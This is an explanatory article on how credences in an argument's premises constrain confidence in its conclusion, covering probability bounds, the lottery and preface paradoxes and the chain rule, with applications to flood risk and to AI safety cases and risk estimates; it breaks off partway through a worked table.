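# Combining Credences in the Premises of an Argument: Logical Propagation and Frequentist Reinterpretation

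## Arguments with uncertain premises

Combining credences in the premises of an argument means working out how confident to be in the conclusion when one is only partly confident in the premises. A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, written as a number from 0 (sure that it is false) to 1 (sure that it is true). The problem belongs to the philosophy of logic, but safety engineers also face it whenever an accident requires several failures at once, as do people who forecast catastrophes from artificial intelligence (AI).

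Take a resident of a river town who reasons like this, with her credence in each claim in brackets:

- **A.** The town's levee is weak. (0.9)
- **B.** A flood above the levee's design height will come within 30 years. (0.8)
- **C.** Nobody will have moved the town, or protected it some other way, by then. (0.7)
- **Conclusion.** The town floods.

A, B and C are the premises, the claims the argument starts from. "Weak" here means that the levee would give way under any flood higher than its engineers planned for; a sound levee has some margin and might hold. With that meaning, the argument is valid, which means that its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. This is the usual definition of validity, found for instance in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013), and it does not require the premises to be true. Validity also does not have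 to come from an argument's grammatical form. If Mary gets a higher mark than John, and John gets a higher mark than Sue, then Mary must get a higher mark than Sue. A similar argument about who beats whom at tennis is not valid, since Mary can beat John, and John beat Sue, on a day when Sue beats Mary.

The tennis example comes from the philosopher Dorothy Edgington. *The Logic of Uncertainty* (Edgington 1995) begins with the resident's question: if someone recognizes an argument as valid and thinks its premises are true but isn't sure, how does this constrain what she should think of the conclusion? A student reads a notice that one of two lecturers will give the logic class, meets the better one hurrying the other way, and heads for the pub. A friend objects that the notice may be wrong, and that the lecturer may be lying or about to remember the class, so the conclusion can fail in more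 ways than either premise. Edgington measures such doubts by a proposition's uncertainty, defined as one minus its probability. The resident's uncertainties are 0.1 for the levee, 0.2 for the flood and 0.3 for the town's inaction.

### What the numbers could measure

The resident has written three numbers in the same notation, but quite different things stand behind them.

Whether the levee is weak was settled when it was built decades ago, and the resident's credence is between 0 and 1 only because she does not know the answer. Edgington gives the similar example of a coin that has already landed. A person's opinion about how it fell need not be based on the chance it had of falling that way, because they may have more direct evidence, such as a glimpse of the coin. Likewise, the resident may have seen water seeping through the bank after a storm.

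Floods are different because they recur, so someone can count them in the river records. The share of cases in which an event happens is its relative frequency, and the set of cases counted is the reference class, here perhaps all the years on record for this river. Suppose floods above the design height occurred in about one year in 19, and each year had the same probability of one regardless of what happened in the others. The probability of at least one such flood in 30 years would then be about 0.8, which is the resident's figure.

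That calculation treats the yearly figure as a chance, a probability that belongs to a process in the world regardless of what anyone believes. Chances and frequencies are objective in a way that credences are not. The textbook chapter *Belief as Probability* illustrates this with disagreements. If the resident and her neighbour disagree about the frequency of floods, at least one of them is wrong. But if she is merely more confident than he is that the levee is weak, each credence is a correct measure of that person's confidence.

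Whether the town acts depends on a decision that its council will face once. Nobody can rerun the next 30 years and count how often the council does nothing. One could instead count how often other towns under similar threat do nothing, but would first have to decide which towns are similar.

A person can have a credence in all three cases, since she can be more or less sure of nearly anything. Titelbaum reports in *Precise Credences* that most philosophers take the number to describe her attitude to the proposition, not part of what she believes. So having credence 0.9 that the levee is weak differs from believing outright that "the probability of a weak levee is 0.9". Titelbaum gives two reasons. Children can be more or less confident of things before they have any concept of probability, and a person can be unsure of a probability claim just as she can be unsure of anything else.

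### The rules of probability

Credences, frequencies and chances can all be made to satisfy the same short set of rules, which the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov put into their standard form in 1933. P(X) denotes the probability of a proposition X.

1. No probability is less than 0: P(X) ≥ 0.
2. A logically necessary proposition has probability 1: if X cannot be false, P(X) = 1.
3. When two propositions cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities: P(X or Y) = P(X) + P(Y).

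The axioms imply that P(not A) = 1 − P(A). "The levee is weak or it is not weak" cannot be false, so it has probability 1, and its two halves cannot both be true, so their probabilities add up to 1. The resident's 0.9 for a weak levee therefore commits her to 0.1 for a sound one. The axioms do not require her to start with 0.9. Except for logical and necessary truths, they leave the starting values open, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) points out, and only limit which other values she can consistently combine with them.

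Her three credences concern each premise taken by itself. It also matters how the premises bear on one another, and for this she needs conditional probability, the probability of one proposition on the supposition that another is true. Where P(B) is above 0, the definition is

P(C | B) = P(B and C) / P(B).

Her conditional credence in C given B is the fraction of her probability for a flood that goes to cases in which the town has also done nothing. If she gives 0.56 to "a flood comes and the town has done nothing", the fraction is 0.56 / 0.8 = 0.7, which equals her unconditional credence in C. Supposing that a flood comes then doesn't change her opinion of the council, so B and C are independent for her. But she might think that a river likely to produce a great flood will produce some smaller ones first, and that these would frighten the council into acting. Then she might give the pair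 only 0.52, and her conditional credence in C would fall to 0.52 / 0.8 = 0.65.

Independence in this sense is a property of a person's probabilities, so the same two propositions can be independent for the resident but not for her neighbour, even though they live behind the same levee and under the same council.

### Partial belief and the sure loss

Frequencies obey the probability axioms because they are proportions. For example, the share of years with a flood and the share without must add up to one. It is less obvious why credences, which are states of mind, should obey the axioms. The best-known argument that they should goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey. His *Truth and Probability* (1926) treated probability theory as a branch of logic, "the logic of partial belief", while allowing that statisticians and physicists might mean something else by "probability".

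Such a logic needs a way to measure belief. Ramsey rejected the idea that a strong belief is one that comes with a strong feeling, because people feel almost nothing about what they take for granted. The strength of a belief lies in how far a person is prepared to act on it. One of Ramsey's illustrations is a traveller at a crossroads who thinks one road is probably right and sees somebody across the fields who could tell him. The surer he is, the shorter the detour he will make to ask. Let r be the value of arriving at the right place, w the value of arriving at the wrong one, and f(d) the trouble of a detour of length d. If d is the longest detour he would make, his degree of belief that he is on the right road is

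p = 1 − f(d) / (r − w).

With r = 10 and w = 0, a traveller who would accept at most 2 units of trouble to ask the way believes to degree 0.8 that he is on the right road. At that limit, asking is worth 10 − 2 = 8 to him, the same as pressing on, which is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8.

Bets measure belief in the same way. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the levee is weak and nothing otherwise. For someone whose credence that it is weak is 0.9, the fair price is 90 cents, the price at which she would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket. Ramsey thought this method was basically sound but inexact, because some people dislike gambling and a dollar matters more to the poor than to the rich. The full theory therefore measures the stakes by how much the person wants each outcome, though dollars are good enough for an example.

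Suppose the resident has credence 0.9 that the levee is weak and 0.2 that it is sound. These add up to 1.1, which breaks the rules of probability. A bookmaker sells her a ticket on each claim at the price she thinks fair.

| | Levee weak | Levee sound |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket on "weak", bought for $0.90 | +$0.10 | −$0.90 |
| Ticket on "sound", bought for $0.20 | −$0.20 | +$0.80 |
| Both together | −$0.10 | −$0.10 |

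She has paid $1.10 for two tickets that will together pay exactly $1, so she loses ten cents whatever the state of the levee. If her credences had added up to less than 1, the bookmaker would have made a certain profit by buying the tickets from her at her own prices. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and one can be constructed for every way of breaking the axioms. In 1955, Kemeny and Lehman independently proved the converse: if a person's betting prices obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees her a loss.

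The resident's loss is better read as exposing a contradiction in how she values things. It would be a mistake to rest the argument on the lost money itself, because she can decline to bet and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* observes, a bookmaker who took the other side of each bet would give her a sure gain. She would buy the "sound" ticket for 20 cents but refuse to sell a "weak" ticket for 80 cents, because she values it at 90. Yet the two deals have the same results: she loses 20 cents if the levee is weak and gains 80 cents if it is sound. She accepts the deal under one description and rejects it under the other. Edgington gives a version of the argument along these lines, and Ramsey also called it absurd for a person's choice to depend on the form in which the options are presented.

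On this reading the axioms are rules of consistency. They do for partial beliefs what ordinary logic does for full ones, and like ordinary logic they do not test whether the premises are true. A neighbour with credence 0.05 that the levee is weak and 0.95 that it is sound is consistent, whatever the state of the levee. The axioms are also too demanding in one respect, because they require full confidence in every logical truth, including those nobody has yet proved. Edgington set this difficulty aside by keeping to logic that is easy to recognize. The levee argument is easy in that way, but in a long argument a reader may reasonably doubt whether the conclusion follows at all, which adds to the uncertainty in the premises.

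### Two answers, and who needs them

Logical propagation is one way to work out how sure the resident should be that the town will flood. On this approach, her credences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 are how sure she is of the premises, and she can reason with them without further justification. Because the argument is valid, the probability axioms at least set limits on her credence in the conclusion. If she also specifies how the premises affect one another's probability, she can calculate how sure to be that all three are true.

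The rival answer, frequency restatement, holds that the resident must say what her numbers are about before she combines them. Ramsey reported two forms of this view among supporters of the frequency theory. Some held that partial belief can be defined in terms of frequencies, and others that it can be treated logically only when it is based on observed frequencies. In either form, the resident must replace "I am 0.9 sure that the levee is weak" with something like "nine in ten levees of this age and construction turn out to be weak", and do the same for the flood and the council. If she cannot find such a class of cases, she may be able to state a chance instead. The conclusion's number then comes from combining these claims about the world, and any premise that cannot be restated is left out of the calculation.

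The town council needs the probability of the conclusion to decide whether to pay for a new levee, and none of the resident's three figures is that probability. Engineers of dangerous machinery have faced the same problem for decades. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which broke the failure of a nuclear plant into smaller events, gave each a probability, and used the logical relations between them to calculate the probability of the whole failure. One of its tools was the fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to its possible causes through "and" and "or" gates. The levee argument is in effect a fault tree with a single "and" gate.

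Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, took the reactor study as a model for AI but doubted that its methods carry over unchanged, because those methods assume that engineers can list the ways a system may fail before it does. The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act already calls on companies that sign it to estimate and model systemic risks by "state of the art" methods, but it does not define these methods, and Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on what they are.

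The problem is most acute for P(doom), AI researchers' term for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes it as a subjective probability with no standard method of calculation, based on each forecaster's own assessment of factors such as how soon advanced AI will arrive and how hard it will be to control. There are no past cases to count. Most premises of such a forecast resemble the levee's hidden condition or the council's single decision rather than the river's floods.

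Laying out the steps of an argument carefully does not supply their probabilities. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates existential outcomes that come with an AI-caused, civilization-scale catastrophe from those that arrive without one, such as a gradual and permanent loss of human power. It then adds the two probabilities. For the catastrophe branch it uses the multiplication rule, which is a rearrangement of the definition of conditional probability and does not assume independence. The resulting formula is correct on any interpretation of probability, but it is explicitly not an estimate.

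A great deal of money could depend on how they do so. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) models a benevolent planner who weighs the growth that advanced AI might bring against the risk of extinction. In the model, the planner would pay heavily to reduce that risk even if it were low, and might prefer not to develop the technology at all if the risk could not be eliminated.

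## What the premises guarantee about the conclusion

The resident is 0.9 sure that the levee is weak and 0.8 sure that a great flood will come, so she should be between 0.7 and 0.8 sure that both claims are true. Edgington shows this with two broken matches placed lengthwise in a matchbox. The box is 1 unit long and represents all the possibilities. One match is 0.9 long and covers the possibilities in which the levee is weak. The other is 0.8 long and covers those in which the flood comes. The matches overlap where both claims are true. Laid end to end, they would measure 1.7, which is 0.7 longer than the box, so they must overlap by at least 0.7. They cannot overlap by more than 0.8, the length of the shorter match.

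The overlap represents the possibilities in which both claims are true. The resident's credence in "the levee is weak and a great flood will come" must therefore lie between 0.7 and 0.8. For any two propositions,

max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)).

The lower limit is never below 0, and it equals 0 when the two matches are short enough to lie in the box without overlapping, as with lengths of 0.3 and 0.4. The same limit follows from the rules of probability. Adding P(A) to P(B) counts the overlap twice, so P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B). Since P(A or B) cannot exceed 1, P(A and B) cannot be less than P(A) + P(B) − 1.

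Mathematicians call these the Boole–Fréchet limits. George Boole's work of 1854 contained them implicitly, and Maurice Fréchet derived them in 1935. They hold whether or not the truth of one proposition makes the other more likely, and tightening them requires knowing more than P(A) and P(B).

For a third premise, treat the overlap as a new match and put another one in the box. The smallest overlap so far is 0.7, and the resident's third match is also 0.7 long, since that is her credence that the town will do nothing. These two must overlap by at least 0.4. Each further premise can shorten the overlap by at most its own uncertainty, so for n premises

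max(0, P(A₁) + … + P(Aₙ) − (n − 1)) ≤ P(A₁ and … and Aₙ) ≤ min(P(A₁), …, P(Aₙ)).

The resident's credence that all three of her premises are true must therefore lie between 0.4 and 0.7. The table shows one way to reach each limit, and both columns are consistent with her credences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 in the individual premises.

| What is the case | Credence at the lower limit | Credence at the upper limit |
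|---|---|---|
| All three premises true | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Only the levee premise false | 0.1 | 0 |
| Only the flood premise false | 0.2 | 0 |
| Only the inaction premise false | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Flood and inaction premises false | 0 | 0.1 |
| All three premises false | 0 | 0.1 |

At the lower limit, no two premises are false together, which makes the probability that at least one is false as large as it can be. At the upper limit, whenever any premise is false, the inaction premise is false too. If she treats the premises as independent, multiplying her credences, as described in the next section, gives about 0.5.

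### From the premises to the conclusion

Patrick Suppes and Ernest Adams proved in the 1960s that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. The uncertainty of X, written u(X), is 1 − P(X), and K stands for the conclusion. Edgington gives a proof in four steps.

1. Suppose the argument has a single premise, such as "it is square, so it has four sides". Every possibility in which the premise is true is one in which the conclusion is true, so the conclusion is at least as probable as the premise.
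2. Joining several premises with "and" turns any argument into one with a single premise.
3. By the matchbox, u(A and B) ≤ u(A) + u(B). This is the lower Boole–Fréchet limit written in terms of uncertainty.
4. Repeating the third step covers any number of premises.

Put together, the steps give

u(K) ≤ u(A₁ and … and Aₙ) ≤ u(A₁) + … + u(Aₙ).

The student who went to the pub can use this to answer his friend. She was right that his conclusion could be less certain than either premise, but if he is 0.99 sure of each, he has to be at least 0.98 sure that he is not missing the better lecturer. This guarantee holds only for valid arguments. In the argument about exam marks, credences of 0.9 and 0.8 in the two premises require a credence of at least 0.7 that Mary gets a higher mark than Sue. In the tennis version, which is invalid, the same credences allow a credence of 0 that Mary would beat Sue.

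For the levee argument, the uncertainties add up to 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.6, so the resident's credence that the town will flood must be at least 0.4. The three premises together have the same lower limit, but their upper limit is 0.7, while the conclusion's is 1. "All three premises are true" entails each premise, so it cannot be more probable than the least probable one. "The town floods" entails none of them, since water could come over the top of a sound levee, or a smaller flood could get through a weak one. The resident could therefore consistently be certain that the town will flood while doubting every premise. Any probability of flooding beyond that of the three premises together must come from other ways the town could flood, and the three credences don't specify how likely those are.

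A lower limit alone may not be enough for a decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who might refrain from an action on learning that the probability of a conclusion is at most 0.4, but go ahead if it could be as high as 0.9. Theodore Hailperin and Nils Nilsson extended Adams's results to give the best lower and upper limits for any argument in propositional logic, even when a person can give only a range for each premise. If the resident's credence in the flood is between 0.7 and 0.85, for instance, the lower limit for the conclusion falls to 0.3. They used linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value of a sum under constraints. In practice, the calculation becomes unmanageable as the number of sentences grows.

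In some arguments the lower and upper limits on the conclusion's probability are equal. One example has the premises "p or q" and "if p then q" and the conclusion q, where the second premise is false only if p is true and q is false. The two premises cannot both be false, because whenever the second is false p is true, which makes the first true. The conclusion also entails both premises, so it is false whenever either premise is false. The probability of q is therefore exactly P(p or q) + P(if p then q) − 1. If the premises have probabilities 6/7 and 5/7, the probability of q is 4/7.

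The conclusion's uncertainty reaches this limit exactly when no two premises are ever false together and the conclusion is false whenever a premise is. Adams and Levine showed in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences* (1975) that no general theorem can give a tighter limit. If the premises are consistent and the argument needs every one of them, some probability assignment makes the conclusion's uncertainty equal to the sum of the premises' uncertainties, or to 1 if the sum is greater than 1.

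But such assignments are often strange. To reach 0.4, the resident would have to be sure that if the levee is sound, then a great flood will come, nobody will do anything about it, and the town will stay dry. Adams and Levine observed that the worst cases always involve such extreme dependence, whereas people usually think of premises as separate pieces of information, so that an error in one need not be evidence about the others. Her premises therefore guarantee only 0.4, but that would usually be a poor estimate of how sure she should be.

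### Premises that are not all needed

Even apart from dependence, the sum of the uncertainties can be too pessimistic when an argument contains premises it doesn't need. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with four premises, p, q, r and s, and the conclusion "p and (q or r)". The premises have probabilities of 10/11, 9/11, 9/11 and 7/11. Their uncertainties add up to 9/11, so the conclusion is only guaranteed a probability of at least 2/11. But the conclusion follows without s, and dropping s lowers the sum to 5/11 and raises the guaranteed minimum to 6/11.

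There is still some slack, because the argument needs q or r but does not need both. Adams and Levine dealt with this by looking at which premises one would have to remove to make the argument invalid. Call a set of premises essential if the conclusion no longer follows without them, and minimal if no smaller part of the set is essential. Here p forms a minimal essential set by itself, q and r form another as a pair, and s belongs to none. A premise's degree of essentialness, E, is 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal essential set to which it belongs, or 0 if it belongs to none. The refined theorem weights each uncertainty by this number:

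u(K) ≤ E(A₁)u(A₁) + … + E(Aₙ)u(Aₙ).

| Premise | Uncertainty | Degree of essentialness | Weighted uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 1/11 | 1 | 1/11 |
| q | 2/11 | 1/2 | 1/11 |
| r | 2/11 | 1/2 | 1/11 |
| s | 4/11 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 9/11 | | 3/11 |

The limit on the conclusion's uncertainty falls to 3/11, so the conclusion's probability is at least 8/11. The weights aren't needed to get this limit in this example, since p and q entail the conclusion by themselves and their uncertainties also add up to 3/11.

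The premises guarantee more when the conclusion doesn't need all of them. Suppose the town has three pumps, any two of which can keep it dry, and the resident is 0.9 sure that each will work. If she drops one pump from the argument and relies on the other two, the conclusion's uncertainty is at most 0.2. If she keeps all three, each premise has a degree of essentialness of 1/2, because the conclusion still follows without any one premise but not without two. The uncertainty is then at most 0.15. It reaches 0.15 if the pumps only fail in pairs and each of the three pairs has probability 0.05. If the pumps fail independently, the uncertainty is only 0.028.

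Adams and Levine thought that most everyday reasoning from many premises has this sort of redundancy. Their example is a telephone survey of 1,000 people, of whom 629 say that they are Democrats. Each answer is credible, but it would be rash to conclude that exactly 629 of those called are Democrats, since one wrong answer could make that false. It is much safer to conclude that at least 600 are. In a simpler version, all 1,000 say that they are Democrats and each answer has an uncertainty of 0.02. The probability that every answer is true could then be as low as zero, but the uncertainty of "more than 900 are Democrats" is at most 0.2. This is because the expected number of false answers is 20, whatever the dependence between them, and the conclusion fails only if at least 100 are false. If the probability of that were above 0.2, the expected number would be higher than 20.

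Redundancy does not always reduce the worst-case uncertainty this much. Suppose someone compares every pair of ten photographs, 45 pairs in all, and reports each time that the two show the same person. If each report has an uncertainty of 0.1, the conclusion that all ten show one person can still have an uncertainty as high as 0.5. Adams and Levine compared this with the case where errors are independent and every way of grouping the photographs by person is equally likely beforehand. The uncertainty is then 0.02 or less, even if each report has only a two-thirds chance of being right. They called such inferences "deceptively deductive". The conclusion follows logically, but our confidence in it comes mostly from a non-logical assumption about how errors occur.

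### The lottery and the preface

When an argument needs all its premises, the guarantee disappears quickly as premises are added. Ten premises with credence 0.9 each have uncertainties that add up to 1, so they guarantee nothing about the conclusion. The same is true of a hundred premises at 0.99. In general, premises with an uncertainty of ε each guarantee something only if there are fewer than 1/ε of them.

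Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox is an example of the worst case. A fair lottery has a million tickets, one of which will win. The premises are "ticket 1 will not win", "ticket 2 will not win" and so on. Each has probability 0.999999, and together they entail that no ticket will win, which is certainly false. The premises' uncertainties add up to exactly 1, and they don't overlap because two tickets cannot both win. *Probabilistic consequence relations* (Égré and Ripley, 2024) gives a version with three tickets. "Ticket 1 will lose" and "ticket 2 will lose" each have probability 2/3. Both are true only if ticket 3 wins, so their conjunction has probability 1/3, exactly the lower Boole–Fréchet limit.

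This is a paradox only for someone who thinks of belief as all or nothing. It seems reasonable to believe what is extremely probable, and to believe "A and B" if one believes A and believes B. But anyone who applies both principles to each of a million tickets ends up believing that no ticket will win, while knowing that one will.

The preface paradox raises the same problem without a lottery. An author has checked every statement in her book and believes each of them, but writes in the preface that there are bound to be mistakes somewhere. She believes each statement without believing that they are all true, and this seems sensible. The case differs from the lottery, whose rules make one of the premises false, because the rules of probability do not force the author to expect an error. If the book contains 1,000 statements and she is 0.999 sure of each, she can consistently have any credence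 from 0 to 0.999 that all are true. Her experience with previous books gives her good reason to pick a low one. By the argument used for the survey, she must still be at least 0.99 sure that more than 900 of the statements are true.

Edgington takes the two paradoxes as evidence for degrees of belief. Someone who is almost certain of A and of B should be at most slightly less confident of "A and B", which explains why the principle looks right. But her confidence can fall further with each claim she adds to the conjunction. A person who recognizes only belief, disbelief and neither cannot represent these small drops. The principle would be safe if "belief" meant complete certainty, but then we would believe hardly anything.

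### As strong as the weakest premise

The philosopher John Pollock denied that doubts accumulate. He held that a deductive argument's conclusion is exactly as well supported as the argument's weakest premise. For the levee argument, the conclusion's support would be 0.7. If every premise were at 0.9, the conclusion would also be at 0.9, whether there were ten premises or a thousand.

Pollock argued mainly from the way people reason. We draw a conclusion and use it as a premise for the next one, without counting the assumptions we have relied on. If every premise reduced the support for the conclusion, a long deduction from well-supported premises could end in a conclusion we had no right to believe. We would have to work out that conclusion's probability separately before relying on it, and it would be hard to see what the deduction was for.

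The rule has an obvious problem with the lottery, because it would make "no ticket will win" as well supported as "ticket 1 will not win". Pollock's answer was that the premises defeat one another. They are equally well supported but cannot all be true, since some ticket wins, so none of them is justified. This answer is reasonable for lotteries. But suppose a factory packs light bulbs in batches of 1,000, and each bulb independently has a 0.99 chance of working. Every bulb in a batch could work, so the premises do not conflict and Pollock's answer does not apply. The rule then gives 0.99 to the claim that a whole batch works, although nearly every batch contains a dud.

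For credences, the smallest premise probability is the upper Boole–Fréchet limit on the probability that all the premises are true. The two are equal only when the least probable premise is false in every case where any other premise is false, as in the right-hand column of the resident's table. Using the smallest premise probability as a general rule leads to credences that violate the probability axioms. With a fair die, "it will not land on 1" and "it will not land on 2" each have probability 5/6, so the rule gives 5/6 to "it will land on neither". But the probability that it lands on 1 or 2 is 2/6, so the two credences add up to 7/6, which makes a Dutch book possible.

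Pollock could reply that he was measuring justification, not probability, so the axioms do not apply. That would protect the rule but make it less useful. A council deciding whether to pay for a new levee needs a number it can weigh against the cost, and the weakest-premise figure need not fall when somebody adds another doubtful step to the argument. Deduction is still useful under the probability calculus, because a valid argument from a few very probable premises guarantees a very probable conclusion. The conclusion's uncertainty is at most the sum of the premises' uncertainties, so each further premise lowers the guaranteed probability by no more than its own uncertainty.

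### Dividing a risk allowance

People who build dangerous systems often use the theorem in reverse. They start with the largest probability of failure they will accept, δ, and work out how sure they need to be of each premise. Any uncertainties that add up to δ or less will do, so they can choose how to divide δ among the premises. *CENTRY* (2026), which proposes a model for monitoring an AI system's risks over time, divides it equally. The model tracks three components of risk over T steps, and each must stay within a set bound at every step, so there are 3T claims, each of which may fail with probability δ/(3T). With δ = 0.05 and ten steps, each share is about 0.0017, from which the developer must also subtract a margin for errors in the probability estimates. Equal shares are easy to use but can be wasteful, and a developer with better information can give more of δ to the claims that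 are hardest to secure.

The same arithmetic applies to safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined part of a case about the misuse of AI in cyberattacks. Its claim is that if a new type of AI-enabled attack appears, the developer will detect it and take the system offline within seven days. Three things have to go right:

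- monitoring detects the attack within one day;
- staff update the safety case within five days of that;
- the developer takes the system offline within one more day.

The fragment has seven components, counting the conditions on which these steps depend. Barrett and colleagues found that one would need 99.3% confidence in every component to be 95% confident in the claim. Dividing the allowed uncertainty of 0.05 equally among the seven components gives about 0.007 each.

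They got almost the same figure by assuming that the components are independent. When doubts are this small, two of them are rarely both right, so guarding against the worst case, in which no two are ever right at once, barely raises the confidence each component needs. (The sum of the doubts is exact in that worst case, not when the doubts are independent, as their paper says.) Reaching 99.3% at all is difficult, particularly for claims about the future. A full safety case also has far more than seven components, and with seventy, each would need about 99.93%.

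The method comes from Assurance 2.0, a framework for safety arguments developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), they argued that no single measurement could capture how much confidence a safety case deserves, but the framework included ways to calculate a probability. One was the "sum of doubts", in which doubt in a claim is one minus the assessor's confidence in it, and doubt in a main claim is at most the total doubt in its sub-claims. This bound is the theorem of Suppes and Adams. The numbers are credences in the sense used here. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) describes them as subjective judgments, preferably reached by consensus, although assessors can combine them with measurements such as test results.

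The 2025 report no longer recommends the sum of doubts for general use. Calculated confidence keeps falling towards the top of a large argument, almost regardless of its content, so the final figure is always very low. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with the seven-day claim, using confidences of 48% for detection, 81% for revision and 56% for removal. The doubts add up to 1.15, which leaves a guarantee of 0. Multiplying the confidences gives 21.8%, which they consider the right answer in this case because each later figure assumes that the earlier steps succeeded.

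A guarantee of 0 means that the three percentages alone are compatible with certain failure, not that the safeguards will fail. Anyone who wants a higher figure has to say something about how the steps are related. In Bloomfield and Rushby's new method, assessors do this for each step of the argument. Their comparison of formulas shows how much it matters, since three sub-claims with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8 give results from 0.55 for the sum of doubts to 0.997 for sub-claims that each support the main claim independently.

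One of the formulas is a plain average, which gives 0.85. Bloomfield and Rushby intend it for sub-claims that cover separate and equally important parts of the possible circumstances, such as different hazards. It would be wrong to use it where every sub-claim has to be true, since the probability that all three are true cannot be above 0.8. They also report an objection from Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway. Two sub-claims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but splitting the stronger one into ten smaller claims, each also at 95%, raises the average to 90.9% without any new evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the example is contrived, because an assessor should be less confident in each piece of evidence after dividing it up. The sum of doubts errs in the opposite direction, since the same split lowers the probability it guarantees from 45% to zero.

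Developers can also change what they are trying to prove. Barrett and colleagues contrast the claim that a system poses no cyber risk with the weaker claim that the probability of harm above a certain size is at most some stated figure. It is easier to be confident in the weaker claim, but that claim includes a probability, and the assessor's confidence in the claim is a separate number. They compare this to a forecaster who predicts sun all day and whose predictions of sun are wrong one time in twenty. The 95% is how much to trust the forecast, not part of the forecast.

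## Multiplying along a chain of premises

The resident's three credences leave her anywhere between 0.4 and 0.7 on whether all her premises are true. To get a single figure, she has to say how the premises bear on one another, which she can do with conditional probabilities. Rearranging the definition of P(B | A) gives

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A).

"A and B" is itself a proposition, so the same rule joins it to C: P(A and B and C) = P(A and B) × P(C | A and B). Putting the two lines together gives the chain rule:

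P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B).

A fourth premise would add the factor P(D | A and B and C), and so on. The chain rule does not assume that the premises are independent, because each factor is conditional on the premises before it. She can take the premises in any order, so she can start with whichever one makes the later questions easiest to answer.

Multiplying her unconditional credences assumes independence. The product, 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504, is correct only if her opinion of the council would stay the same when she supposes that the levee is weak and a great flood comes. If she thinks smaller floods would frighten the council into acting first, the last factor might be 0.65, and the product falls to 0.468. If she instead thinks the levee is weak because the town has never had money for repairs, and so won't have money to move either, the last factor might be 0.75,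 and the product rises to 0.54.

Multiplying the premises' probabilities can give the wrong answer even when every pair of premises is independent. Suppose two fair coins are tossed. The claims "the first landed heads", "the second landed heads" and "they landed the same way" each have probability 0.5, and supposing any one of them true leaves the probability of either other one at 0.5. But the first two claims together entail the third, so the probability of all three is 0.25, not the 0.125 that multiplying gives.

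People multiplying probabilities can easily lose track of whether each one is conditional on other premises. The biblical scholar Robert Stein doubted that anyone could reconstruct the history of Q, a lost text that most New Testament scholars think Matthew and Luke used. He gave five of the necessary hypotheses probabilities of 90%, 80%, 60%, 50% and 40%, and multiplied them to get a little over 8%. The Secular Frontier's *In Defense of Dwindling Probability* points out that Stein seems to give the fifth hypothesis a probability of both 40% and 8%. The calculation makes sense if 40% is the probability of the fifth hypothesis supposing that the other four are true. If each figure were instead the probability of a hypothesis taken by itself, the probability that all five are true could be anywhere from 0 to 40%.

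### Two premises at 60%

A correspondent named Charles put the problem to the philosopher William Lane Craig, who defends several deductive arguments for God's existence. One of them is the kalām cosmological argument:

1. Everything that has a beginning has a cause.
2. The universe had a beginning.
3. So the universe has a cause.

Charles asked what would follow if he found each premise 60% convincing. The product is 36%, so it seemed he had to reject the conclusion. Craig answered that the product is only a lower limit, so the conclusion's probability "can be no lower than 36%, but could be much higher".

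Charles's credence in the conclusion could be much higher than 36%, since the universe might have a cause even if some things begin without one. It could also be lower, because the 36% figure assumes that the premises are independent. Without that assumption, the lower limit is 0.6 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.2. Charles would be at that limit if he gave credence 0.2 to both premises being true, 0.4 to only the first and 0.4 to only the second, and thought the conclusion false whenever either premise was false. His credence in the second premise, supposing the first, would then be one third. Some dependence in this direction is natural here, because a person might suspect that if the universe began, it is the one exception to the rule that beginnings have causes.

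Craig also said that if the premises are together more than 50% probable, then so is the conclusion. This is correct, but Charles's guess that each premise needs a probability of at least 70% is too low. Each needs more than about 71% if the premises are independent, and more than 75% to guarantee the result without assuming independence. Craig's own position is safer, because he regards the first premise as virtually certain. If its probability is 1, the two premises together are as probable as the second, so his credence in the conclusion must be at least as high as his credence that the universe began.

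He advised Charles to concentrate on whether the premises are true, since if they are, the conclusion must be true too. That does not help someone who has considered the premises and is still unsure.

### A shared cause

Dependence can matter far more in a longer argument. Suppose a burglar has to open six locks to reach a safe, and the owner assigns a probability of 0.5 to his opening each one. If the outcomes are independent, the probability that he opens all six is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%.

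Now suppose that one locksmith fitted all six. The owner thinks it equally likely that the locksmith was bad, in which case the burglar has a 0.9 chance at every lock, or good, in which case he has a 0.1 chance at every lock. Each lock considered separately still has a probability of 0.5, since half of 0.9 plus half of 0.1 is 0.5. But the probability that the burglar gets through all six is

0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶ = 0.266,

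or 26.6%, about 17 times the figure for independent locks. The chain rule gives the same answer if the owner updates her opinion of the locksmith at each step.

| Lock | Probability of getting through, given success at all earlier locks | Probability of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
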